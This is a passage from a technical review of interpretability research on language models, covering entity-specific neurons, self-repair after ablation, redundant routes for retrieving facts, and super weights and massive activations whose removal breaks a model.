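To test whether a candidate neuron matters, the researchers multiplied its activation by a factor that they lowered from 1 to −3 in 20 steps. They scored recall using the log-probability of the right answer. The intact model scores 1, and the baseline is the same answer's likelihood when the prompt contains an unfamiliar name. At a factor of −3, recall of facts about Obama fell to 0.123, while recall of facts about Trump stayed at 0.996.

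This is a large loss. Suppose the right answer normally has a probability of 50%, but 0.5% when the name is unfamiliar. If a score of zero corresponds to the unfamiliar name, a score of 0.123 means a probability of about 0.9%.

The procedure that Yona and colleagues call "negative ablation" reverses the neuron's influence, whereas deletion only removes it. If the neuron's activation is 5, deletion sets it to 0, a change of 5. Multiplying it by −3 sets it to −15, a change of 20, so the neuron adds its value vector in the opposite direction at three times the usual size.

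Multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 can spoil an answer that would survive deleting the neuron. Suppose the neuron contributes 2 logits to "Michelle" on a question about Obama's wife, and "Michelle" leads the next candidate by 5. Deleting the neuron leaves a lead of 3. Multiplying its activation by −3 changes its contribution from 2 to −6, which puts "Michelle" 3 logits behind. The neuron can disrupt recall, but the model might manage without it. Yona and colleagues describe neurons as necessary for recall if multiplying their activation by −3 disrupts it. To support that description, they would have to show that recall also fails when the activation is multiplied by 0, and they give no figure for this.

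The stable score for Trump also doesn't show whether a strong signal from the Obama neuron would disturb facts about Trump. The procedure multiplies the neuron's activation by −3, so an activation close to zero stays close to zero. If the activation is 0.02 on a prompt about Trump, for example, it changes only to −0.06. The stable score is what one would expect if the neuron is barely active on such prompts, which is evidence of selectivity.

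Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed automatic checks. A neuron had to cause a substantial loss for its own entity without making the model's output break down, and whether it was in an early layer also counted. The pass rate was 54% for people and 68% for places. All 16 candidates in layer 0 failed. Several of their entities have names that end in a common word, such as "Back to the Future" and "Doctor Who", so the search may have found neurons that respond to that word.

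### Activating a neuron without the name

In the second test, the researchers replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?". They set the model's internal state at the placeholder to an average over many entities, then set the candidate neuron to a value based on its activation for the missing entity. The model passed if the first token of a correct answer was among its five most likely next tokens.

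The researchers had 262 questions about the 131 entities that had passed the first test. The model passed only 109 of these questions with the name present, and the researchers reported results on those 109, because activating a neuron can't restore an answer the model doesn't give even with the name. With the right neuron activated, the model passed 69 of the 109 (63.3%). It passed two (1.8%) with the average state alone, and two when the researchers activated a different entity's neuron.

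The 109 questions concerned 79 entities. Activating a single neuron was enough for 41 of them, and activating the top five raised the number only to 42. The extra neurons would probably have helped more if identity were spread evenly over many neurons. But the placeholder already carried the state of an average entity, so the neuron only had to steer the model from "some famous entity" towards a particular one.

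The researchers also chose how strongly to activate the neuron. They set it to

average + α × (value for this entity − average)

and tried nine values of α, from 1 to 200, keeping the best one for each entity. With α = 1, the neuron has its normal activation for that entity. If its average is 0 and its normal value for Obama is 5, then α = 200 sets it to 1,000, far outside anything that occurs when the model reads ordinary text.

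Yona and colleagues concede that picking the best strength may make the results look too good. This selection probably can't account for most of the effect. If a wrong neuron had a 1.8% chance of success at each of the nine strengths, the best of the nine would succeed at most about 16% of the time, far below 63.3%. The researchers did not report results at a fixed α, so we don't know how often the normal strength would have been enough.

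A more serious doubt is that the neuron might raise the probability of every word associated with Obama, including "Michelle", whether or not the question is about his wife. Such priming could put the right answer among the top five without the model retrieving the fact that Michelle is his wife. Yona and colleagues mention this possibility. One way to check would be to activate the neuron on a question about Obama's birthplace and see whether "Michelle" becomes more likely there too.

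### Does each neuron belong to one entity?

The full list pairs 200 entities with 197 different neurons, because three neurons appear twice. Japan shares one with the Empire of Japan, Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy with Helen of Troy.

The names in each pair end in the same word, and the search uses activations at the last token of the name. The shared neurons may therefore respond to the word "Madrid" or to the city, rather than separately to the city and the club. The neuron for Troy passed the suppression test on questions about Troy but failed it on questions about Helen. This is consistent with a neuron tied to the city, so "the Helen of Troy neuron" is a misleading name.

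The last word of a name does not always determine its top neuron. Mexico and New Mexico end in the same word but have different top neurons, in layers 1 and 4. Different strings can also lead to the same neuron. Most misspelled and reworded versions of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron as the correct name. "FBI" and the bureau's full name also shared a neuron, as did versions of "Paris" written in several scripts. A neuron that recognised only one token could not behave like this. These checks covered only three entities, though, and New York and New York City have different neurons, possibly because "New York" can also mean the state.

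Finding one neuron for each entity doesn't show how many entities each neuron responds to. Yona and colleagues compared 200 names, and a neuron that looks specific among those could respond to hundreds of others. The first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B contain about 114,000 MLP neurons, while English Wikipedia has millions of articles. If the model can recognise more than a small fraction of those subjects, many must share neurons or have no neuron of their own. The researchers found the clearest effects for popular entities and do not claim that every entity has a cell.

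*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) describes a less localised representation of entities. In five language models, the internal states for different mentions of the same entity tended to cluster, with scores between 0.66 and 0.9 on measures similar to precision and recall. The information that distinguished entities lay along a few directions. This is compatible with entity cells, since a single neuron in an early layer could push the residual stream along such a direction.

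### Weaker results in six other models

Yona and colleagues ran the same search on six more models. The closest match to the original results came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is the original model after further training to follow instructions. It had the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 neurons passed the suppression test. The neurons evidently remain after this extra training, but the match is not independent confirmation because the two models share most of their training.

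In Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family, the top neurons were again mostly in early layers, but their effects were weaker. A stricter filter left only 42 entities for the activation test. The comparison between Obama and Trump was noisy in this model, so the researchers also presented one between London and Paris, which gave a cleaner separation. Because they chose this second comparison for its clearer result, it is weak evidence about the typical entity.

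The table compares the original model with models from four other families. To pass the activation test here, the neurons had to bring the right answer to at least 30% of its normal probability and clearly outperform the controls. The researchers activated up to five neurons per entity and again searched for the best activation strength.

| Model | Passed suppression test (of 200) | Also passed activation test | Share of all 200 entities |
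|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | 37.5% |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 11.5% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |

Far fewer neurons passed the first test in OLMo-7B than in Qwen2.5-7B, but those that passed did about as well on the second test as those in Qwen2.5-7B. In the plotted OLMo example, suppressing the neuron also impaired recall for the control entity. Across the four models outside the Qwen family, alternative forms of a name led to the same top neuron only 30% to 50% of the time.

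Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data might explain why Qwen2.5-7B stands out. Another possibility is that the other models identify an entity through several neurons together, which a search for the single best neuron could miss. The search method can strongly affect the results. *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, for neurons tied to a type of relation instead of an entity, the results depended on which internal signal the method used to pick them. Other researchers do not appear to have published a replication or critique of the entity-cell study as of October 2026.

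### Access to facts stored elsewhere

Yona and colleagues describe entity cells as points of access to "distributed factual circuits", which hold the facts. This fits the design of an MLP neuron. The Obama neuron's value vector is the same whatever the question, so later components must produce "Michelle" for one question and "Hawaii" for another. The vector might only identify Obama, or it might carry several facts about him from which later layers select one. Neither of the two tests can distinguish these possibilities.

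Some later steps may also depend on few neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) studied questions that require a model to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons encoded individual steps, such as finding the state, and manipulating those neurons changed the model's output. Interference at any of several points could therefore prevent the model from retrieving a fact, even though no single point holds the whole fact.

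Yona and colleagues also tried to change one fact about Obama, his wife's name, while preserving six others, including his birthplace and party. They searched for a change to the model's whole internal state at his name, with a separate adjustment for each dimension. Scaling only his neuron would have given them little control over which fact changed.

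## Do language models compensate for a deleted component?

Deleting a component of a language model often lowers the score of the right answer by less than the component had added to it. Later parts of the model change their output and partly compensate for the loss. This self-repair complicates every deletion experiment on a language model, including those on knowledge neurons and entity cells, because a component can contribute a lot to an answer and still seem unimportant when deleted.

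Self-repair may occur because a spare component takes over from the deleted one. It may also occur because some components normally lower the leading answer's score, and lower it less once the component that raised it is gone. The answer can then survive even though nothing has replaced the lost component. Researchers have found signs of both, but they disagree about how much each explains.

### Direct and total effect

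*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measures a component's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to an answer's logit, with every other component held at its normal value. The total effect is how much the logit changes when researchers ablate the component and let all later components respond.

Suppose an attention layer adds 2 to the logit for "baseball", and a later layer reads its output and adds 1 more. The attention layer's direct effect is 2, but its total effect is 3, because ablating it also removes the later layer's contribution. One would therefore expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect. Now suppose the later layer instead adds 1.5 more than usual when the attention layer is missing. Ablation then lowers the logit by only 0.5, and self-repair accounts for the other 1.5.

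A logit is the sum of the layers' contributions, so researchers can compare each contribution before and after an ablation to find which layers changed.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues tested this in a 7-billion-parameter model with the same design as DeepMind's language model Chinchilla. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at the last token with that layer's output on other prompts, a method called resample ablation, and repeated this for each layer separately. They then measured how the logit of the intact model's top answer changed.

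For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The two measures were only weakly correlated, except in the late layers. In one example, the researchers ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off, though they acknowledge that the model only partly compensates for the loss.

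They also found that late MLP layers, which often lower the logit of the leading answer, lower it less when an attention layer that promotes the answer is missing. For example, if an attention layer adds 4 to the answer's logit and a late MLP layer subtracts 2, together they add 2. If the MLP layer subtracts nothing once the attention layer is removed, the logit falls by only 2, even though no other component has supplied the answer.

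To measure the compensation, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in all later layers and compared the sum with the direct effect of the ablated layer. The relationship was closest at attention layer 23 of 32, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance. That figure measures how well the line fits, not how much of the loss the later layers restored. If they always restored exactly half, a straight line would explain all of the variance. The amount restored depends on the slope of the line, which was below 1 for every attention layer after layer 13, so compensation was incomplete. It was strongest in the middle layers, where the researchers estimate that it restored about 70% of the lost logits.

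That 70% combines both kinds of change, in proportions that vary with depth. Growth in later attention layers contributed considerably more when an earlier layer was deleted. When layer 23 was deleted, almost all of the response came from MLP layers that suppressed the answer less. Layer 23 is therefore poor evidence for spare attention heads, even though its compensation was the most predictable.

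The measure is also uninformative about the first few layers. Ablating them does great damage, but they have almost no direct effect on the answer because later layers have to process their output first.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

Wang and colleagues (2022) found an earlier example of self-repair in GPT-2 Small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, they studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". They found attention heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence and called them name movers. When they ablated these heads, other heads, which they called backup name movers, began to contribute the name. Some heads that normally lower the name's score also lowered it less.

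Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 had developed backup components because it was trained with dropout. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without any dropout, so self-repair does not require it, though dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2. They conjecture, but did not test, that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would favour networks that can work without one.

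The word "backup" may also be misleading. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, report that the backup heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text when no component has been deleted. These heads sit in later layers than the name movers, and they also started copying names when researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Both groups therefore seem to respond to the same cue. In the intact model, the name movers may remove that cue before it reaches the later heads.

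Self-repair fits what Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and many layers each reduce the error that remains in it. If an early head fails to make a correction, a later head can still make it. The hypothesis therefore predicts self-repair even without dedicated spare components. It probably does not apply to every component, because some basic types of head, such as those that copy information from the previous token, do not seem to be repaired. Rushing and Nanda call their discussion of the hypothesis speculative.

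### Self-repair on ordinary text

The Chinchilla and GPT-2 experiments used narrow sets of prompts, and the Chinchilla experiments ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads in models running on ordinary text. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens from the model's training dataset. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

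Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair on average, but the repair was incomplete. It also varied so much from token to token, even for the same head, that a single percentage for a model or a head is a poor summary. On some tokens there was almost no repair, while on others it was larger than the head's original contribution, so the model gave the right token a higher score without the head.

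Part of the repair involves no attention head or MLP neuron at all. Before a model calculates its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division by the new value, S′, amplifies whatever is left. With logits measured relative to their average, the change in the right token's logit is

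(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S is 2% larger than S′. Deleting the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21. Normalization alone offsets 0.29 of the 0.5 logits the head contributed.

This repair protects the answer less than it seems to, because normalization also scales up the logits of rival tokens. If the nearest rival has a logit of 13, the right token's lead falls from 2 to 1.53, compared with 1.5 without the change in normalization. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number cannot change which token ranks first, so this kind of repair can raise the measured logit without correcting a wrong answer.

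Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They calculated a percentage for each token and capped it between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere in the paper, they say normalization explains up to about 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 logits and self-repair is 0.3 logits, 30% of the direct effect is 0.15 logits, while 30% of the self-repair is 0.09. They caution that the estimate is better evidence that the effect exists than of its exact size.

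Compensation also depends on the type of ablation. On the 2% of tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, normalization amplified the remaining logits in 90.66% of cases under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zeroing another head's output sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been contributing to it. Only normalization could have caused this, because the model has no attention or MLP layer after that head.

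The suppression that McGrath and colleagues found in MLP layers also depended heavily on a few neurons at a time. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda ablated one late attention head and looked for the neuron, among the 11,008 in the last MLP layer, that compensated most for the loss. In over 40% of cases, that neuron restored at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. These neurons had often been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation.

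The neurons that contributed most to repair differed from one prompt to another. In Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. The researchers also suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer change slightly after an ablation, and that many of these changes cancel out. Looking only at the neurons with the largest repair therefore makes the process seem simpler than it is. The researchers conclude that self-repair is unlikely to have one clear mechanism.

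### Opposition that exists before the deletion

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that one mechanism explains the apparent compensation. They propose that some units always push against the model's answer, in proportion to a signal from an earlier unit. On this account, removing the signal also removes the push, and nothing switches on in response. An experimenter who sees only the state after the deletion mistakes the loss of the push for a repair.

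To test this, researchers asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that had the same subject and wording but a different final attribute. For each model, they used only the pairs it judged correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs. They measured each verdict by its margin, which is the average logit of the right verdict words minus the average logit of the wrong ones.

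One "core" neuron in Llama-3-8B, and two in each of the other three models, contributed much of the model's verdict on whether a statement was true. The Llama-3-8B neuron promotes words such as "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false". These core neurons signal the verdict on statements about many different subjects, so they do not store particular facts.

The researchers then varied the core's signal gradually instead of just deleting it. Let m be the midpoint between a core neuron's activations on the two statements of a pair, and let d be half the difference, taken as the activation on the statement being judged minus that on its partner. They set the activation to

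m + λd

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1, the neuron has its normal activation. At λ = 0, it no longer distinguishes the two statements. At λ = −1, it has the activation that belongs to the partner.

In a small invented model, the core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and −2 on its false partner, so m is 2 and d is 4. The core neuron adds 3λ logits to the margin, one later neuron adds −λ, and everything else adds 6.

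| Dose λ | Core activation | Added by the core | Added by the later neuron | Added by everything else | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 6 | 3 | −1 | 6 | 8 |
| 0 (signal removed) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 5 |
| −1 (opposite signal) | −2 | −3 | 1 | 6 | 4 |

Removing the signal takes away the core's 3 logits, but the margin falls by only 2. The later neuron follows the same rule, −λ, before and after the removal, though an experimenter might report that it had repaired a third of the damage. Ahmad and colleagues call such a unit a counterweight.

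The third row shows another problem with ordinary ablation. Setting the core's activation to zero does not remove its signal here, because zero is not the midpoint. On the true statement, zero is a dose of −0.5, which favours the wrong verdict. On the false statement, it is a dose of +0.5, which leaves half the signal in place. Replacing the activation with its value on some other text gives a dose that depends on that text. These differences in dose could explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda found between tokens.

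In the real models, the researchers measured a later unit's contribution by replacing its activation with the value it takes on the partner statement, while they held the core at the matching dose. The contribution is the amount of margin this erases. According to their linear law, it equals

own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of a unit's contribution that does not depend on the core, and γ measures how strongly the unit responds to the core. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on. For one neuron in Llama-3-8B, own is −0.015 and γ is −0.032. The law predicts contributions of −0.047 at the normal dose, −0.015 with the signal removed, and +0.017 with the opposite signal. The measured averages were about −0.05 at the normal dose and +0.02 with the opposite signal.

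This neuron therefore still pushes slightly against the right verdict when the signal is absent. It starts to push toward that verdict only when the dose falls below about −0.5. The fitted lines for the strongest counterweights in the other three models also cross zero at negative doses. For these units, removing the signal would reduce the opposition without turning it into support, so the removal would not create a new source of the answer.

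### How well the linear law fits

Before varying any dose, the researchers chose units whose output promotes or suppresses words related to truth or falsity. The core could reach 81 of these, most of them MLP neurons and the rest directions in the output of attention heads or MLP layers. The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 of the 81, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The high share of counterweights may reflect how the researchers chose the units, so the share across a whole model could be different.

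A line can fit poorly even when its slope is reliable. In the simplest version of the fit, the line explains less than a fifth of the variation for several of the 68 units. As a better test, Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and then predicted contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The median error was 9% of a unit's range of response, which makes a sudden switch at some threshold unlikely for most of the units. But the new doses lay between the fitted ones, where many smooth curves would have predicted about as well as a line. Beyond −1, most responses levelled off, so the law holds only for roughly the range of signals that occurs naturally.

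The weights offer some independent support. A later unit's γ tended to be larger, regardless of sign, when what the unit reads from the residual stream more closely matched what the core writes into it. The rank correlation was between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. However, the match predicted the unit's ordinary contribution to the verdict about equally well, so it is not specific to the response to damage.

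Ahmad and colleagues also returned to the name-copying task in GPT-2 Small. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. They conclude that the backup behaviour there is the release of an influence already active in the intact model. Another mechanism may explain the other three heads.

The counterweights also differed greatly in effect. When the core carried the opposite signal, one neuron in Gemma-2-9B restored 17% of the lost margin on true statements and 25% on false ones. Overriding the strongest counterweight in Llama-3-8B reduced the remaining margin on true statements by only 1.7%, so a linear response in that neuron could not account for much self-repair on this task.

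Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons the researchers checked. This does not contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate, because swapping in an opposite signal does not necessarily shrink the residual stream the way deleting a component does.

The study uses only one task and reads the answer from a single token. It is still unclear whether the law also describes the growth of attention layers in the Chinchilla-type model, or repair while a model writes longer text.

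### How much of the verdict depends on the core

Swapping the opposite signal into the core neurons removed between 52.7% and 56.6% of the total verdict margin in the four models. Removing the signal without replacing it would probably reduce the margin less, because the swap, like the reversal of entity cells, also pushes toward the opposite verdict. In the invented model above, the swap lowers the margin from 8 to 4, while removing the signal lowers it only to 6.

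If the real models respond linearly, removing the signal would reduce the margin by half as much as the swap does, or about 26% to 28%. The published margins at stronger doses suggest that the response is slightly nonlinear. A quadratic curve through the first three margins gives a loss of 25% to 26% in each model. These are rough estimates because the third margin comes from a dose beyond the natural range. Still, a quarter of the margin is a large share for one or two neurons, though most of the margin would remain without their signal.

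In the models with two core neurons, changing both at low doses moved the later units by more than the sum of the movements from changing each one alone. Ahmad and colleagues attribute this to the other core still carrying part of the signal when they change only one. The two cores therefore appear to be partly redundant, even if the later counterweights are not backups for either of them.

### More than one route to a fact

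A model may also be able to produce the same fact through different sets of layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for such sets in Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). For each model, they used 2,000 prompts that it answered correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German".

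The researchers first looked for the layer by which the model had processed the name enough to answer. They copied the internal state at "Angela Merkel" from one layer into all later layers, which prevented any further processing of the name. They took the earliest layer at which the model still answered "German" as the end of the route. On average, this was layer 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, counting from 0.

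Next, they tested which layers up to that point were necessary. They ran the model on a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", and saved its internal states. Starting from the initial vector for "Angela Merkel", they tried to jump over as many layers as possible, filling the skipped layers with the states for "Bill Gates". If the answer changed to "English", they tried a shorter jump. In their illustration, a jump to layer 5 fails, a jump to layer 4 works, and the next jump lands on layer 8. The layers where the jumps land form the route.

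To find an alternative, they repeated the search and allowed the route to end at any layer, including much later ones.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the first route | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| First routes that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different alternative route | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative route | 9.47 | 10.47 |
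| Average last layer of the alternative route | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The lengths include the initial vector, so a typical first route in Llama has about five layers. Two thirds of Llama's first routes skip no layers, so the term "non-contiguous" in the paper's title describes Qwen better than Llama.

When the researchers gave each model the final state of the route but filled all earlier layers with the wrong name, Llama failed on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen on 56.05%. In those cases, the rest of the model evidently needed some of the route's earlier states as well as the final one. For about a third of the prompts in each model, the start of the first route also worked with the end of the alternative one, so some facts have more than two workable routes.

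Hochman and colleagues conclude that a fact is distributed over several layers and that this may explain why the best place to edit a fact often differs from the place where tracing finds it. But some of the five necessary layers may store no part of the fact and may only combine the parts of a name or put the information into a form that later layers can use. The experiment also tested whole layers, each with thousands of neurons, so it does not show whether a necessary layer's contribution depends on many neurons or a handful.

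The figures of 80.1% and 82.7% also do not give the chance that a fact would survive the loss of a layer. An alternative route counts as different unless it matches the first exactly, so the two may share layers, and losing a shared layer could break both. But the search may also have missed other routes, because it took the longest workable jump each time and did not try every combination.

The alternative routes may also depend on the experiment. When Hochman and colleagues filled the skipped layers with a copy of the last useful state instead of the wrong name, the average alternative route in Llama ended at layer 17.73 rather than 13.93. They say it is unclear whether the intact model uses these later layers to retrieve the fact. The layers may be remnants of training that work only when an experiment forces the computation through them.

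## The few units whose removal breaks a whole language model

A language model can often partly compensate for the loss of an attention head or even a whole layer, but it cannot do this for every component. In some models, setting one weight out of billions to zero leaves the model unable to write a sensible sentence, although setting thousands of other large weights to zero does little harm.

### One weight in Llama-7B

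Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, use the term "super weight" for a single weight whose removal breaks the whole model. In Llama-7B, the super weight is one entry in the value vector of an MLP neuron in layer 2, counting from 0. That vector has 4,096 entries, one for each dimension of the residual stream. Removing the super weight is therefore a smaller change than deleting the neuron, which would remove all 4,096.

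| Change to Llama-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Perplexity on web text | Average accuracy on seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67 | 7.08 | 70.1% |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 6.08 | 7.57 | 69.2% |
| Super weight removed | 1,211 | 764 | 35.1% |
| Super weight removed, its main effect restored | 721 | 476 | 50.1% |

Without its super weight, the model scored only slightly above the roughly 29% expected from guessing on these tasks. Some of the 7,000 other weights were larger than the super weight, so size alone doesn't explain its importance. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigned "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

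The super weight matters because its neuron is also unusually active. Multiplying the weight by the neuron's activation produces a huge value in one dimension of the residual stream, and this value stays the same size through the later layers. Removing the weight shrinks the value by 75%. When Yu and colleagues restored the value without the weight, the model regained about 42% of the accuracy it had lost. That figure may be too high, because the scores on two of the seven tasks match the intact model's to two decimal places. Such a match is unlikely at a perplexity of 721 and could be a copying error. On the other five tasks, the model regained about 31% of the lost accuracy.

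Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined have three or fewer super weights. Phi-3-mini has six, but their published positions show that all six belong to only two MLP neurons.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) removed the published super weights from five models, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in each (*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*). In five other models, they picked weights by size alone, and removing these had no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal. But the original search looked for spikes in activation, so those five models may have super weights that a search by size missed.

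### Small sets of units in 21 models

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched for critical units in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added random noise to a model's input 100 times and ranked the units by how much their activations changed. They then set a growing set of units to zero, adding one at a time in ranked order, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

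| Model | Units masked | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5 | 10.88 | 1.48 million |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23 | 61.05 | 1,280 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 28 | 9.36 | 807 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

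Llama-3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. A perplexity of 1.48 million is worse, which means the damaged model assigns high probability to wrong tokens. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, for example, answered simple questions with strings of backslashes.

The models in the last three rows took more masked units to break, and the damage was smaller. When Qin and colleagues required a hundredfold rise in perplexity instead of a tenfold one, masking 1,000 units in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was not enough. The counts come from a ranked list, so a set of 23 or 45 may include units that contributed nothing to the damage.

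In other models, the decline was sudden. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B has three critical units. On a question about the capital of France, it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.738 with one unit masked, 0.457 with two and 0.000005 with all three. The decline was also sudden in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so it is not an artifact of measuring in probabilities. Masking the second unit lowered the log-odds by 1.2, and masking the third lowered them by 12.

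Testing these units one at a time would not have revealed their importance. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has four of them, and its normal perplexity is 17.9. Masking any one raised perplexity to at most 18.5, and masking any three raised it to at most 24.9. Masking all four raised it to 1.59 million. Any one of the four is enough to prevent the collapse, so there is redundancy even within this small set.

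Three models of about 70 billion parameters scored zero on all seven benchmarks after masking. Guessing would score 25% on one of these benchmarks, which consists of four-choice questions, but the researchers marked incoherent responses as failures. The models therefore could not give coherent answers, though they may still have had the knowledge needed to answer.

### What counts as a neuron here

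Qin and colleagues describe their result for the 72-billion-parameter model as the loss of 3 neurons out of 1.1 billion. That model has 80 layers with 29,568 MLP neurons each, about 2.4 million in all. Even counting every output of every weight matrix in its attention and MLP blocks gives only about 6.9 million. Qin and colleagues do not explain how they reached 1.1 billion, which is roughly 160 times that count. They probably counted the same component many times, for example once for each token position.

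Most of the critical "neurons" are outputs of the down-projection, the matrix that holds the value vectors of a block's neurons, rather than MLP neurons themselves. Each output is the sum of what all the neurons in the block add to one dimension of the residual stream. Masking one output in the 72-billion-parameter model removes the contributions of 29,568 neurons, but only to one of 8,192 dimensions.

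The researchers also masked values in the two matrices that feed the MLP neurons, which comes closer to deleting neurons in the usual sense. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, masking the ten highest-ranked values raised perplexity from 17.9 to 73.6, and masking 1,000 raised it to 307. The damage is serious, but both figures are far below 1.59 million, so the headline result doesn't show that a large model collapses when it loses three MLP neurons. The super weights are better evidence that one MLP neuron can be indispensable, because deleting a neuron also removes any super weight in its value vector.

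### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already described the huge values that super weights produce. It defines a massive activation as a value in the residual stream that exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. A short prompt produces at most four of them among roughly 40,000 values. They occur in two fixed dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Yu and colleagues found that model's super weight in one of these two dimensions, number 2,533.

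In the layer where these activations first appear, Sun and colleagues set them either to zero or to their average over 100 sequences of other text.

| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| | Set to average | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
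| | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| | Set to average | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. The models therefore need the massive activations, but they don't need them to vary with the text. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as biases, which are constants a network adds whatever its input.

Qin's critical units are probably closely related to massive activations. Both arise mainly in the down-projection, and in one model the search found the same three critical units for 16 texts in five languages. Results from multiplying the critical units' activations by a fixed factor, instead of zeroing them, also fit this connection.

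| Factor applied in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 5.54 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 | 3.85 million |
| −1 | 25.8 |

Reversing the units' sign did far less harm than zeroing them, so a large value with the wrong sign does less damage than zero. Normalization may explain why halving the activations had so little effect, since the model rescales the residual stream before every block as well as before the logits. Suppose a token has one value of 2,000 and 4,095 values of 0.2. After normalization, the large value becomes 64 and the small ones 0.006. If the large value is halved to 1,000, it still becomes 64, and the small ones become 0.013. If it is set to zero, the small values become 1, about 156 times their normal size, and the next block receives a very different input.

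By the same calculation, a factor of 0.3 should do little harm, yet perplexity rose to 2,194. Normalization is therefore not the whole explanation, and a threshold may be involved. Yu and colleagues measured a similar perplexity of 1,211 in Llama-7B after removing the super weight, which left a quarter of the activation in place. The remaining activation may explain why removing a super weight is less destructive than masking a whole set of critical units.

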